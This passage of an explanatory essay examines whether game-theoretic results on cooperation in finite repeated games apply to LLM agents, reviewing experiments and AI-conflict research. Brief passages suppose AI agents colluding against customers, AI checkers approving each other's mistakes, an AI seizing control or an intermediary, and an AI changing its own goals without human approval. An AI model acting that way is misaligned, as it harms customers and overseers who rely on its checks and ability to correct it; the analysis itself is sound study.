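Neither trend held among the larger models. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time, about twice as often as GPT-5.3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 36 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures are imprecise because there was only one game per combination. The 95 percent confidence interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro runs from 26 to 46 percent.

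Developers have since released newer models, and research has not kept up. Shifts of this size make it unsafe to guess how a successor will play. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026) tests GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two other models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Affonso's main version. It runs each condition thirty times, which reduces the influence of chance.

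### Recognizing a finite game without reasoning back from its end

A model may react to the words "ten rounds" without working out what they imply. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for this in Qwen 2.5, a family of openly available models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models played a ten-round public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so players lost 0.6 tokens for each token they contributed, whatever the others did.

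People in this game start by contributing about half of their tokens and then give roughly 0.9 tokens less each round. The models' average contributions instead rose slightly at every size.

The largest model, in the version trained to follow instructions, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave a probability that the game would continue than when it gave a fixed length. Smaller models showed no such difference. But when the prompt identified the final round, even the largest model contributed its usual amount, apart from one exception that did not recur.

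Teo concludes that the language model has learned to associate fixed-length games with less cooperation and does not reason through the rounds. That fits the results, though the model also contributes in a round it knows to be the last, and avoiding that takes simpler reasoning than backward induction. When Teo told the model what the other players contributed on average, it raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each additional token in that average, much like people who cooperate conditionally. It resembles the player in Seven's model, who follows one rule throughout the game and cannot make an exception for the last round.

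Several of Affonso's models did defect at the end, so Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in models with more than 32 billion parameters. But Qwen 2.5 is an older model family and the two studies used different games, so size may not explain the difference.

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, compared prisoner's dilemmas with a stated last round to ones that ended at random, using six earlier language models and an existing experiment with people. Some games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds. Others continued after each round with probability 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which gives the same expected lengths. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves.

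| Expected rounds | Models, fixed length | Models, random ending | People, fixed length | People, random ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 33 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 21 | 38 | 10 | 27 |
| 4 | 24 | 38 | 21 | 38 |

The first row compares two ways of describing a one-round game, either as having one round or as having zero probability of continuing after the first. The models cooperated twice as often when the prompt gave the probability. Claude 3.5 cooperated every time with that wording, but only 38 percent of the time with the other. People behaved almost the same way with both.

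With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the chance of continuing is at least 54 percent. People cooperated more when that chance rose past this threshold, from 50 to 75 percent, but the models did not. The models seem to have responded more to the mention of possible further rounds than to how likely those rounds were.

Other models take the approaching end into account. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Google's Gemini Pro play games with a fixed number of rounds, in which they either divided up a shared resource or chose how much to produce as rival firms. In their written reasoning, the agents calculated how many rounds were left. Yao and colleagues summarize the behavior with a formula in which the weight an agent gives the others' payoffs is proportional to the share of the game that remains, so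 it falls to half its original value by the halfway point.

This gradual decline matches neither backward induction nor the 1982 model of Kreps and colleagues, in which cooperation lasts until near the end. The experimenters also encouraged cooperation in their prompt for the resource game, explaining how low bids would benefit everyone and telling agents to punish opponents who exploited them.

### Cooperation when nobody states the length

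The backward argument applies only if the players know which round is the last. In March 2026, Pechon-Elkins and Chun released a study in which seven models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could make promises to each other. The study compared the models' cooperation with the prediction of backward induction. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), they reported that the models in their experiment had not known which round was the last.

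The first version described the game length as random, with a maximum that the players knew. Under Kavka's argument, even a known maximum is enough to unravel cooperation. But when Pechon-Elkins and Chun checked the records, they found that every game had lasted 15 rounds and that the prompts had shown the current round number but nothing about the length.

The researchers withdrew the comparison because cooperation can be an equilibrium when players do not know which round is last. In the corrected data, the models cooperated in 89 to 95 percent of rounds, and cooperation did not collapse at the end.

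The check also showed that an apparent fall in cooperation, to 76 percent in later rounds, came mostly from the software. The software limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, or pieces of words, and the reasoning model Kimi K2 often used these up before stating a move. The software recorded the resulting empty answers as defections, which affected 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves.

GPT-5 Mini took part in both this experiment and Affonso's. When the game's length was stated, it cooperated 6 percent of the time. When the length was hidden, it must have cooperated in more than a third of its rounds, because the seven models together defected too rarely for its rate to be lower. The hidden length may explain part of the difference, but the players could also exchange promises, and Affonso's figure includes games other than the prisoner's dilemma.

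### What ten rounds can show about reputation

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last, a pattern Affonso compares to the reputation equilibrium of Kreps and colleagues. We can calculate whether their 1982 theorem predicts anything for a game this short.

Affonso's main prisoner's dilemma pays 5 points for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Subtracting 1 from each payoff and dividing by 2 turns these into 2, 1, 0 and −0.5, so *a* = 2 and *b* = −0.5. By the formula from the 1982 proof, the number of remaining rounds above which a rational Row surely imitates tit-for-tat is then

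6/δ + 2.

A ten-round game starts with ten rounds remaining, which exceeds this threshold only if δ, the initial chance that Row is a tit-for-tat player, is greater than 75 percent. If δ is 1 percent, the threshold is 602 rounds.

The limit on the total number of rounds with any defection becomes 32/δ + 10, where δ is the probability Column assigns to facing tit-for-tat. Even if Column were certain of facing tit-for-tat, the limit would be 42 rounds, so the theorem does not guarantee any mutual cooperation in a ten-round game. If Column put the probability at 1 percent, a game would need more than 3,210 rounds before the theorem guaranteed any.

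Affonso's other versions of the dilemma don't help either. In two of them, exploiting a cooperator earns 6 or 7 points, so players who take turns exploiting each other do at least as well as steady cooperators. The 1982 assumptions exclude such payoffs. In the remaining version, no amount of doubt is enough to guarantee imitation at ten rounds.

Defecting from the start is therefore consistent with the theorem, though a model may also have good reason to cooperate. The strategy in Rasmusen's example, cooperating until the opponent defects or the last round arrives, breaks even here if the opponent has a 5.3 percent chance of playing grim trigger. Cooperation in a ten-round game neither confirms nor refutes the theorem for small doubts, particularly when nobody has measured what the model believes about its opponent.

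In the 1982 model, a rational Row defects by round 9 because a reputation is of no use to it in round 10, the last round. A player who cooperates through round 9 and defects in round 10 is therefore behaving like Column, who thinks the opponent may be a tit-for-tat player, rather than like Row, who pretends to be one.

Gemini 3 Pro's opponents were all fixed strategies, and several of them reciprocated cooperation. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth is the best reply to tit-for-tat and involves no deception. Affonso notes that the Gemini 3 models often wrote about "trust" and "reputation" before round 10 and about defecting once they reached it. A player in either role could change its wording this way.

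### Reasoning, memory and beliefs about the opponent

Additional reasoning could make a model better at backward induction or at estimating the benefits of cooperation. Affonso tested two models with extended reasoning switched on and off. Cooperation hardly changed, moving from 39.8 to 39.3 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5 to 26.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reasoning did improve both models' scores in games that test strategic depth.

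Comparisons between separately trained models are less consistent. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost always defected, whether the ending was fixed or random. In Affonso's games, DeepSeek-R1 cooperated 37 percent of the time, somewhat more often than DeepSeek-V3, which does not use extended reasoning.

A reasoning model may defect without reasoning back from the last round. *SODE* (2026) reports that such models often calculated the expected payoff of a single round and defected on that basis. The same calculation leads to defection in an endless game, which would explain why o1 and DeepSeek-R1 defected even with a 75 percent chance of another round. *SODE* also tests prompts that direct the model's attention to the long term. If a model cooperates when given these prompts, it probably defected earlier because it ignored future rounds,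 not because it correctly analyzed the ending.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied both the ending of the game and the value of a good reputation. Their agents were told to pursue their own long-term interest. They changed partners after every round, so they could not repay favors directly. In some games, they could comment publicly on how others had behaved.

With a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to help their partners, with or without this gossip. In endless games, four reasoning models never helped without gossip, but helped 69 to 100 percent of the time with it. These models cooperated when a good reputation could benefit them and seldom otherwise, which in theory is the best strategy for selfish players. GPT-4o Mini, which does not use extended reasoning, helped 36 percent of the time in endless games without gossip, even though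 it had nothing to gain.

The design does not fully isolate the effect of reasoning, since most of these models also differ in other ways. Zhu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.1 with and without extended reasoning, and the difference was small. The model never helped without gossip, and with gossip it helped 94 percent of the time without extended reasoning and 100 percent with it. Reputation in their study also differs from reputation in the 1982 model, because it is a public record that future partners can consult and does not require anyone to suspect that a player is committed to a fixed strategy.

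Limited memory cannot explain the last-round cooperation in Affonso's games. Neyman's argument concerns players who cannot count to the last round, but the prompts included the round number, so the models did not have to count. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in a round that the prompt identified as the tenth of ten. To test Neyman's mechanism, an experimenter would have to state the game's length once, leave the round number out of later prompts, and vary how many earlier moves the model can see.

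In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) collected almost 32,000 written explanations from older models that played prisoner's dilemmas with random endings. The models often discussed how long the game might last and which strategy the opponent was using, and Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning shaped the models' choices.

The explanations are not always sound, though. One from a Gemini model gave a 25 percent chance that the game would end as a reason to pursue short-term points. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation whenever the chance of continuing is at least one half, and here it was 75 percent. The explanation also mentioned that the opponent had already defected twice, which was a better reason to defect.

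After each sentence of a model's reasoning, *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) estimates the probability the model assigns to its opponent being an unconditional cooperator, and the probability that the model will defect. The games last 30 rounds, but the models are told only that another round is likely, so the experiment cannot show how beliefs affect play before a known last round. If the prompt stated the last round, the same method could test whether a model cooperates because it assigns some probability to its opponent being committed to a fixed strategy.

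*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares models that play 100 rounds against one opponent with models whose opponents keep changing, much as Andreoni and Miller compared partners with strangers. But the models with changing opponents also receive no history of how each opponent has played. If they cooperate less, the cause could be the lack of a shared future or the missing history.

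A player who imitates a committed type plans one thing and displays another. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a gap by having GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick write a private plan, announce a move to the group and then choose. The models played six games of ten rounds each, none of them a prisoner's dilemma. In the conditions where the models broke the most announcements, more than 90 percent of the breaches were already in the private plans. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model decides.

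Claude Opus 4.6, the most cooperative model in Affonso's study, never broke an announcement in one of these games but broke 62 percent of them in another. A broken announcement was not always an attempt to exploit others. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, the Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

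## Whether the theorems apply to AI agents and their conflicts

AI agents are beginning to search, compare and buy on people's behalf, and later systems may bargain over much more than purchases. The theorems of Kreps and colleagues and of Neyman seem to imply that such agents will mostly cooperate if they are slightly less than perfectly rational, but this conclusion depends on assumptions that AI agents may not meet. Neither paper draws this conclusion about AI.

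### The reassuring argument

No real agent is perfectly rational, and AI agents are unlikely to be an exception. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) warns that advanced AI systems may follow a complex network of rules of thumb that no utility function would easily capture. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) cites experiments in which language models did not act consistently on the probabilities they stated.

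The 1982 theorem requires only a small doubt about the other player, and AI agents have grounds for a larger one. In the running example, a 1 percent chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player is enough for cooperation in a game of ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in more than half of the final rounds it played, so an agent that doesn't know which model it faces has good reason to suspect that it faces a cooperative one. A few such models could therefore influence many calculating ones, which gain by being mistaken for cooperative ones. Software can also easily play long games. With a 1 percent doubt, the general bound allows defection in at most 1,606 rounds, which is less than 2 percent of a relationship of 100,000 automated transactions.

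Developers could also create cooperative agents on purpose. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had copies of GPT-5.1 play experts and customers in a 16-round market. Customers could not tell whether they had a big or a small problem, so an expert could cheat by selling them a cheap treatment that would not work or an expensive one they did not need. By default, the experts tried to cheat throughout. They rarely did so when prompted to dislike unequal payoffs or to prefer high combined payoffs. The change was imprecise, though, because experts who disliked inequality also gave customers much more unnecessary treatment.

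A capable enough agent might even commit itself by changing its own goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) might do this to make its promises more believable. Other agents would need to be able to observe its goals at least partly. The same change could make its threats more believable, and the paper lists blackmail among the possible uses.

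Kang proves that if agents that choose partly at random learn to predict each other's moves, and eventually respond almost as well as possible to what they have learned, their play ends up close to a Nash equilibrium. Each agent must start by giving some probability to the strategy the other actually uses. The result doesn't guarantee cooperation, because mutual defection in every round is a Nash equilibrium too. The theorem also covers only endless games, in which perfectly rational players can cooperate anyway.

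Kang also had two copies of the language model Qwen 3.5-27B play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The game lasted at least 200 rounds, and each round from then on had a 75 percent chance of being followed by another. The prompt described a cooperative strategy and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. Agents that guessed the other's strategy and then simulated the results of several possible replies followed the cooperative path in 99.5 percent of rounds 190 to 200. Agents that chose a move directly, or predicted only the other's next move, never did. When the agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy results, those that simulated replies followed the path 72.7 percent of the time. So such agents can keep to a cooperative plan suggested to them, but the experiment does not test whether they would find one themselves or keep to it if they knew which round was the last.

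### Agents that keep a transcript

Neyman's theorem requires at least one player whose memory is small compared with the length of the game. An AI agent that keeps a full transcript stores two bits per round, one for its own move and one for its opponent's. A transcript of a 10,000-round game therefore takes 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. If both agents keep transcripts, each has about twice the memory at which mutual defection becomes the only equilibrium outcome.

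An agent can have a transcript and still use it poorly. The Qwen 2.5 models in Teo's experiment contributed to the common pot even in a round that the prompt identified as the last. Mistakes of this kind may well lead to cooperation, but Neyman's theorem does not predict them, because its players choose the best machine of a given size.

Some agents keep only a summary of earlier exchanges. A 500-word summary can hold several thousand bits, so the memory limit would begin to matter only in games of several thousand rounds. Even then, the theorem would show only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. The theorem is more likely to apply when an AI agent deals repeatedly with a crude program, such as one that sets prices by a simple rule, because only one of the two players has to be limited.

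Operators who pay for every word their agents read may shorten the record of past play to save money, which could make cooperation harder. When each state of an automaton lowers a player's payoff, players drop the threats they never use, and those threats protect cooperation.

### What others can find out about an agent

Cooperation in the 1982 model depends on doubt about whether a player is rational, which AI developers might remove. Anyone with access to a model can test it thousands of times. All its copies have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, so testing one copy provides information about the rest. If testing made it common knowledge that two agents were both rational and uncommitted, backward induction would apply again. If it showed that one of them played tit-for-tat, the other would cooperate until the last round. Testing therefore benefits committed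 agents by distinguishing them from agents that only imitate them.

An operator's private instructions can change how a copy behaves, as Erlei and Meub's prompts did, so identical weights do not completely settle the question. Evidence of selfishness also does not always end cooperation in practice. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, people cooperated slightly more when they could see their opponents' histories.

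Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) point out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that doubt can also cause conflict, because an agent unsure how willing its opponent is to fight may gamble that the opponent will back down. They suggest that AGIs could solve this by making copies of themselves and letting the copies inspect each other and report back only what the agents need to reach an agreement. However, early AGIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can arrange such an inspection, and some systems may be too complex for anyone to verify.

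Even where doubt remains, it supports cooperation only if agents suspect each other of something benign. Clifton and colleagues describe "unforgiving" agents, which would rather punish an opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement except their favorite. Two grim-trigger players are also unforgiving, but they want the same thing from each other, so they never have to punish. Two unforgiving agents with different favorite settlements would punish each other indefinitely. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the UK charity that published both this work and Clifton's agenda, now studies how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in language models.

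Training could produce spite by accident. Clifton and colleagues observe that an agent selected for doing better than its opponents has a reason to harm them, even when that lowers its own score. In the running example, an agent that cares only about the difference between the two scores gets 0 from mutual cooperation or mutual defection, 2 from exploiting the other player, and -2 from being exploited. Such an agent has no reason to build a reputation for tit-for-tat, because it gains nothing from the long cooperation that this reputation brings.

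### Copies and successors

A reputation is useful only to someone who will still be around later and whom others will recognize. A company can replace the model behind an agent overnight. Partners who had learned to trust GPT-4o Mini, for example, would have been wrong to trust GPT-5 Mini, which seldom cooperated in Affonso's games. A model that acts only to increase its own payoffs also gains little from preserving a good reputation for its successor.

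Copying a model can make its reputation more valuable. Suppose that 1,000 copies of a model each deal with a different partner, and the partners tell each other how the copies behave. A copy that defects with ten rounds to go gains half a point at once, but the other 999 copies could each lose up to ten points of future cooperation, almost 10,000 in total. This deters the copy only if its objective includes the other copies' points. The company that runs all the copies does care about the total, so partners may do better to judge the company than the model.

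Replacing a player can sustain a reputation by renewing others' doubt about the player's type, as in the model by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson. This works best if outsiders cannot tell when a replacement has happened, but AI companies usually announce new models.

Being recognizable may not be enough to make AI agents cooperate. In half of the 16-round conditions that Erlei and Meub ran, customers could recognize each expert and remember how it had treated them. This changed the amount of cheating only slightly, sometimes increasing it, and had no consistent effect on the market's total income. In a comparable experiment with people, reputation helped more reliably. Backward induction implies that reputation will not matter to selfish experts when the last round is known, but the agents probably did not reason this way. The customers focused on low prices and hardly considered what an expert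 stood to gain by cheating, so experts had little reason to fear losing them.

### When a few rounds carry most of the value

The 1982 theorem limits the number of rounds in which anybody defects. This is reassuring if all rounds matter equally, as they do in the model.

Suppose that the running example lasts 1,000 rounds and that all payoffs in the last round are 1,000 times as large as usual. Two rational players will defect in that round whatever has happened before, even if one of them still thinks the other might play tit-for-tat. At best, they cooperate in the first 999 rounds and earn 999 points each out of a possible 1,999. They would lose about half of the value of cooperation even though they cooperated in 99.9 percent of the rounds. If the payoffs in the last round were a million times as large as usual, they would get only about 0.1 percent of that value.

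Placing the important round earlier helps only if enough other rounds follow it. A player who defects in a round with stakes of 1,000 gains 500 points. Cooperation earns one point per ordinary round, so it takes about 500 further rounds of cooperation to outweigh that gain. With only 100 ordinary rounds left, a rational player defects regardless of reputation, because even exploiting the other player in every remaining round would bring only 150 points.

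If powerful AI systems deal with each other in many small matters and then get one chance to seize control, a long record of cooperation would be weak evidence about how they would use that chance. The agents might have cooperated because they value cooperation for its own sake, or only because they expected to gain from cooperation in later rounds.

A war that destroys one side leaves no later rounds. Clifton and colleagues give the example of a country that attacks because it expects its rival to become much stronger. Suppose the two are disputing resources worth 100 points, and each would lose 20 points by fighting. The first country has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today, so it can expect 40 points from attacking. Next year its chance of winning will be only 30 percent, so it could expect only 10 points from a war, and the rival will have no reason to leave it more. The first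 country therefore attacks now unless the rival can guarantee it at least 40 points.

The rival would be willing to give this guarantee, since it would keep 60 points and expects only 20 from a war today. But once the rival is stronger, nothing makes it keep its promise. A small chance that it is the kind of country that always keeps its word does not solve the problem. Even if the rival promised 80 points, which would leave it with the same 20 it expects from a war, the first country would do better to wait only if it thought the promise at least 43 percent likely to hold. By contrast, a doubt of one in a million was enough to produce cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 26 rounds.

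### Cooperation at other people's expense

The prisoner's dilemma includes only the payoffs of its two players. If they are competing sellers, cooperation may mean that both keep their prices high at their customers' expense. Customers would be better off if the sellers reasoned back from the last round and competed from the start. Conditions that make cooperation between AI agents more likely, including those in the 1982 theorem, also make this kind of collusion more likely.

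Pricing algorithms already collude in some conditions. Kang cites Calvano and colleagues (2020) among the evidence that such algorithms can keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Kang also cites a study of German gas stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which linked the adoption of algorithmic pricing to higher profit margins in markets with few competitors. That study is important because it covers real firms, but the link does not prove that the algorithms colluded, because algorithms that react quickly to a rival's price can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium.

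Erlei and Meub report that Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) found signs of tacit collusion among language models playing rival firms that chose how much to produce, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had earlier. According to Kang, such outcomes depend on the prompt's wording and on whether the agents can communicate. A company could therefore unintentionally cause its agents to collude by the way it describes their task.

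Some of this collusion may come from a departure from rationality. Salizzoni and colleagues mention an argument by Abada and colleagues (2024) that learning algorithms sometimes cooperate because they have not explored their alternatives thoroughly, rather than because they have reached a stable equilibrium. If that is right, algorithms closer to ideal rationality might compete harder, which would benefit customers.

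One of Kang's games shows that what is good for the players may not be good for everyone else. Two firms decide in each round whether to run a promotion. If they played only one round, both would run one. Kang suggested a cooperative strategy to the agents in which the firms take turns, and a firm that breaks the pattern faces a price war for two rounds. In the late rounds that Kang measured, the planning agents followed this pattern every time when they knew the payoffs, and about 76 percent of the time when they had to learn them. Kang treats the result as evidence that AI agents can make markets stable. It does support that conclusion, but it also means that shoppers have one promotion to choose from in each round instead of two.

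Honest dealing between a seller and a customer, unlike collusion, creates value that the two can share. In the market that Erlei and Meub studied, theory predicts a total income of 12 points per round if selfish sellers are free to cheat, and 24 if customers can verify which treatment they received and sellers therefore act honestly. A developer who trained agents to return every favor would encourage both this kind of cooperation and collusion. If two AI agents that check each other's work approved each other's mistakes in the hope of lenient treatment later, they would be cooperating at the expense of the people who rely on the checks.

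### Deposits and contracts

Agents can also cooperate before a known last round without irrationality, if something outside the game changes their incentives. *CoopEval* (2026) compares several such arrangements for language-model agents, including mediators that act for the players according to a published plan and contracts under which players share what they gain from each other's cooperation. The agents design the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which to use.

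In the running example, suppose each player signs a contract to pay the other 0.6 points whenever the other cooperates. A player who cooperates gives up half a point but now receives 0.6, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each still earns 1 point. The contract works even in a single round, as long as somebody enforces it.

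The deposits proposed by Salizzoni and colleagues need no payments between the players. Each player decides after every round whether to add to the deposit, and the intermediary returns it at the end unless that player was the first to break the agreement. If a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now, each player in the running example only has to deposit half a point after the second-to-last round. This deposit equals the gain from defecting in the last round, and each player loses just 0.05 points by waiting one round for the refund.

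Salizzoni and colleagues prove that no smaller deposit can sustain cooperation, however long the game is. They find that for most of the prisoner's dilemmas they took from earlier research, the players can build up a sufficient deposit in a game of two or three rounds.

Salizzoni and colleagues suggest that, for AI agents, the intermediary could be a smart contract, a program that holds and releases money automatically. The contract would have to observe whether each agent had cooperated, which is easy if cooperation means making a payment but much harder if it means giving honest advice. The researchers acknowledge that the arrangement "relocates the commitment requirement rather than removing it", since the players must be able to rely on the intermediary.

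The deposit also has to grow with the temptation. In the game whose last round is worth 1,000 times as much as the others, each player would have to deposit 500 points, about half of what it had earned by then. If the last round were worth a million times as much, the deposit would be 500,000 points, but each player would have earned only 999. An agent about to seize control of everything might also seize the intermediary, and then no deposit would deter it.

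Deposits could also support a cartel of sellers that agree to keep prices high, because the method can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than its worst one-round equilibrium does.

### Commitments that help and commitments that clash

AI agents may be able to bind themselves in ways that people cannot. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, discusses agents that can verify each other's commitments. Two such agents could each commit to cooperating if and only if the other has made the same commitment, and they would then cooperate even in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. An agent that committed to anything else would face defection and earn at most 0 instead of 1. Verifiable commitments would also solve the problem of the rising rival, because the rival could bind itself to leave the weaker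 country at least 40 points.

However, an agent that can bind itself to cooperate can probably also bind itself to a demand. DiGiovanni describes two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60 percent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Neither can then back down. In the bargaining models with obstinate types, it is very rare for both players to be truly committed, so one of them nearly always gives in eventually. If AIs can easily lock in demands, such clashes could be far more common.

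A simple calculation gives an idea of how common such conflicts might be. Two agents have to divide 100 points, and each decides whether to lock in a demand for 60 without seeing the other's choice. If neither does, they split the points equally. If only one does, the other accepts 40. If both do, they fight and get nothing. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each locks in the demand 20 percent of the time, so they fight in 4 percent of cases. If the demand is for 80 points, each locks it in 60 percent of the time, and they fight in 36 percent of cases.

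An agent could try to avoid this by promising to withdraw its demand if the other agent has locked in a conflicting one. But DiGiovanni explains that an opponent that knew about the promise could safely lock in a high demand, so the agent may prefer an unconditional commitment.

Making agents more transparent has mixed effects for a similar reason. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Clifton points out in the 2020 agenda that a driver gains by throwing out the steering wheel only if the other driver can see this. But a country that watches its rival closely may notice preparations for a dangerous commitment in time to respond. Clifton and colleagues add that slightly better ways of making commitments could lead to more threats and greater losses, even if perfect ones would prevent conflict.

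DiGiovanni proposes making disagreement less destructive. A "safe Pareto improvement" changes how agents bargain so that all of them end up better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, they could keep their original demands but agree to settle any deadlock with a simulated war. Clifton's agenda gives the basic calculation. If two sides are fighting over 100 points, the first has a 60 percent chance of winning, and a war does 20 points of damage to each, they can expect 40 and 20 points from a real war. A simulated war with the same odds does no damage, so they can expect 60 and 40.

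The losing side still has to accept the result. If the weaker side loses the simulation, it gets nothing by conceding but could expect 20 points from a real war. Both sides would therefore have to commit in advance to accepting the result, which requires the same ability to commit that makes incompatible demands possible.

Agents that expect disagreements to be harmless may also demand more, so DiGiovanni suggests that an agent might agree to such an arrangement only if its participation would not raise the other side's demands. It is not yet clear when each agent would want to take part, and an AI system or its developers could rule out the option by committing to something else too early. For instance, a developer might forbid an AI from changing its goals without human approval, which would stop it from adopting a safer way of bargaining when it could not reach a human. DiGiovanni reported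 in April 2026 that models were mostly poor at reasoning about these arrangements, and planned to test whether they recommend irreversible commitments without considering the alternatives.
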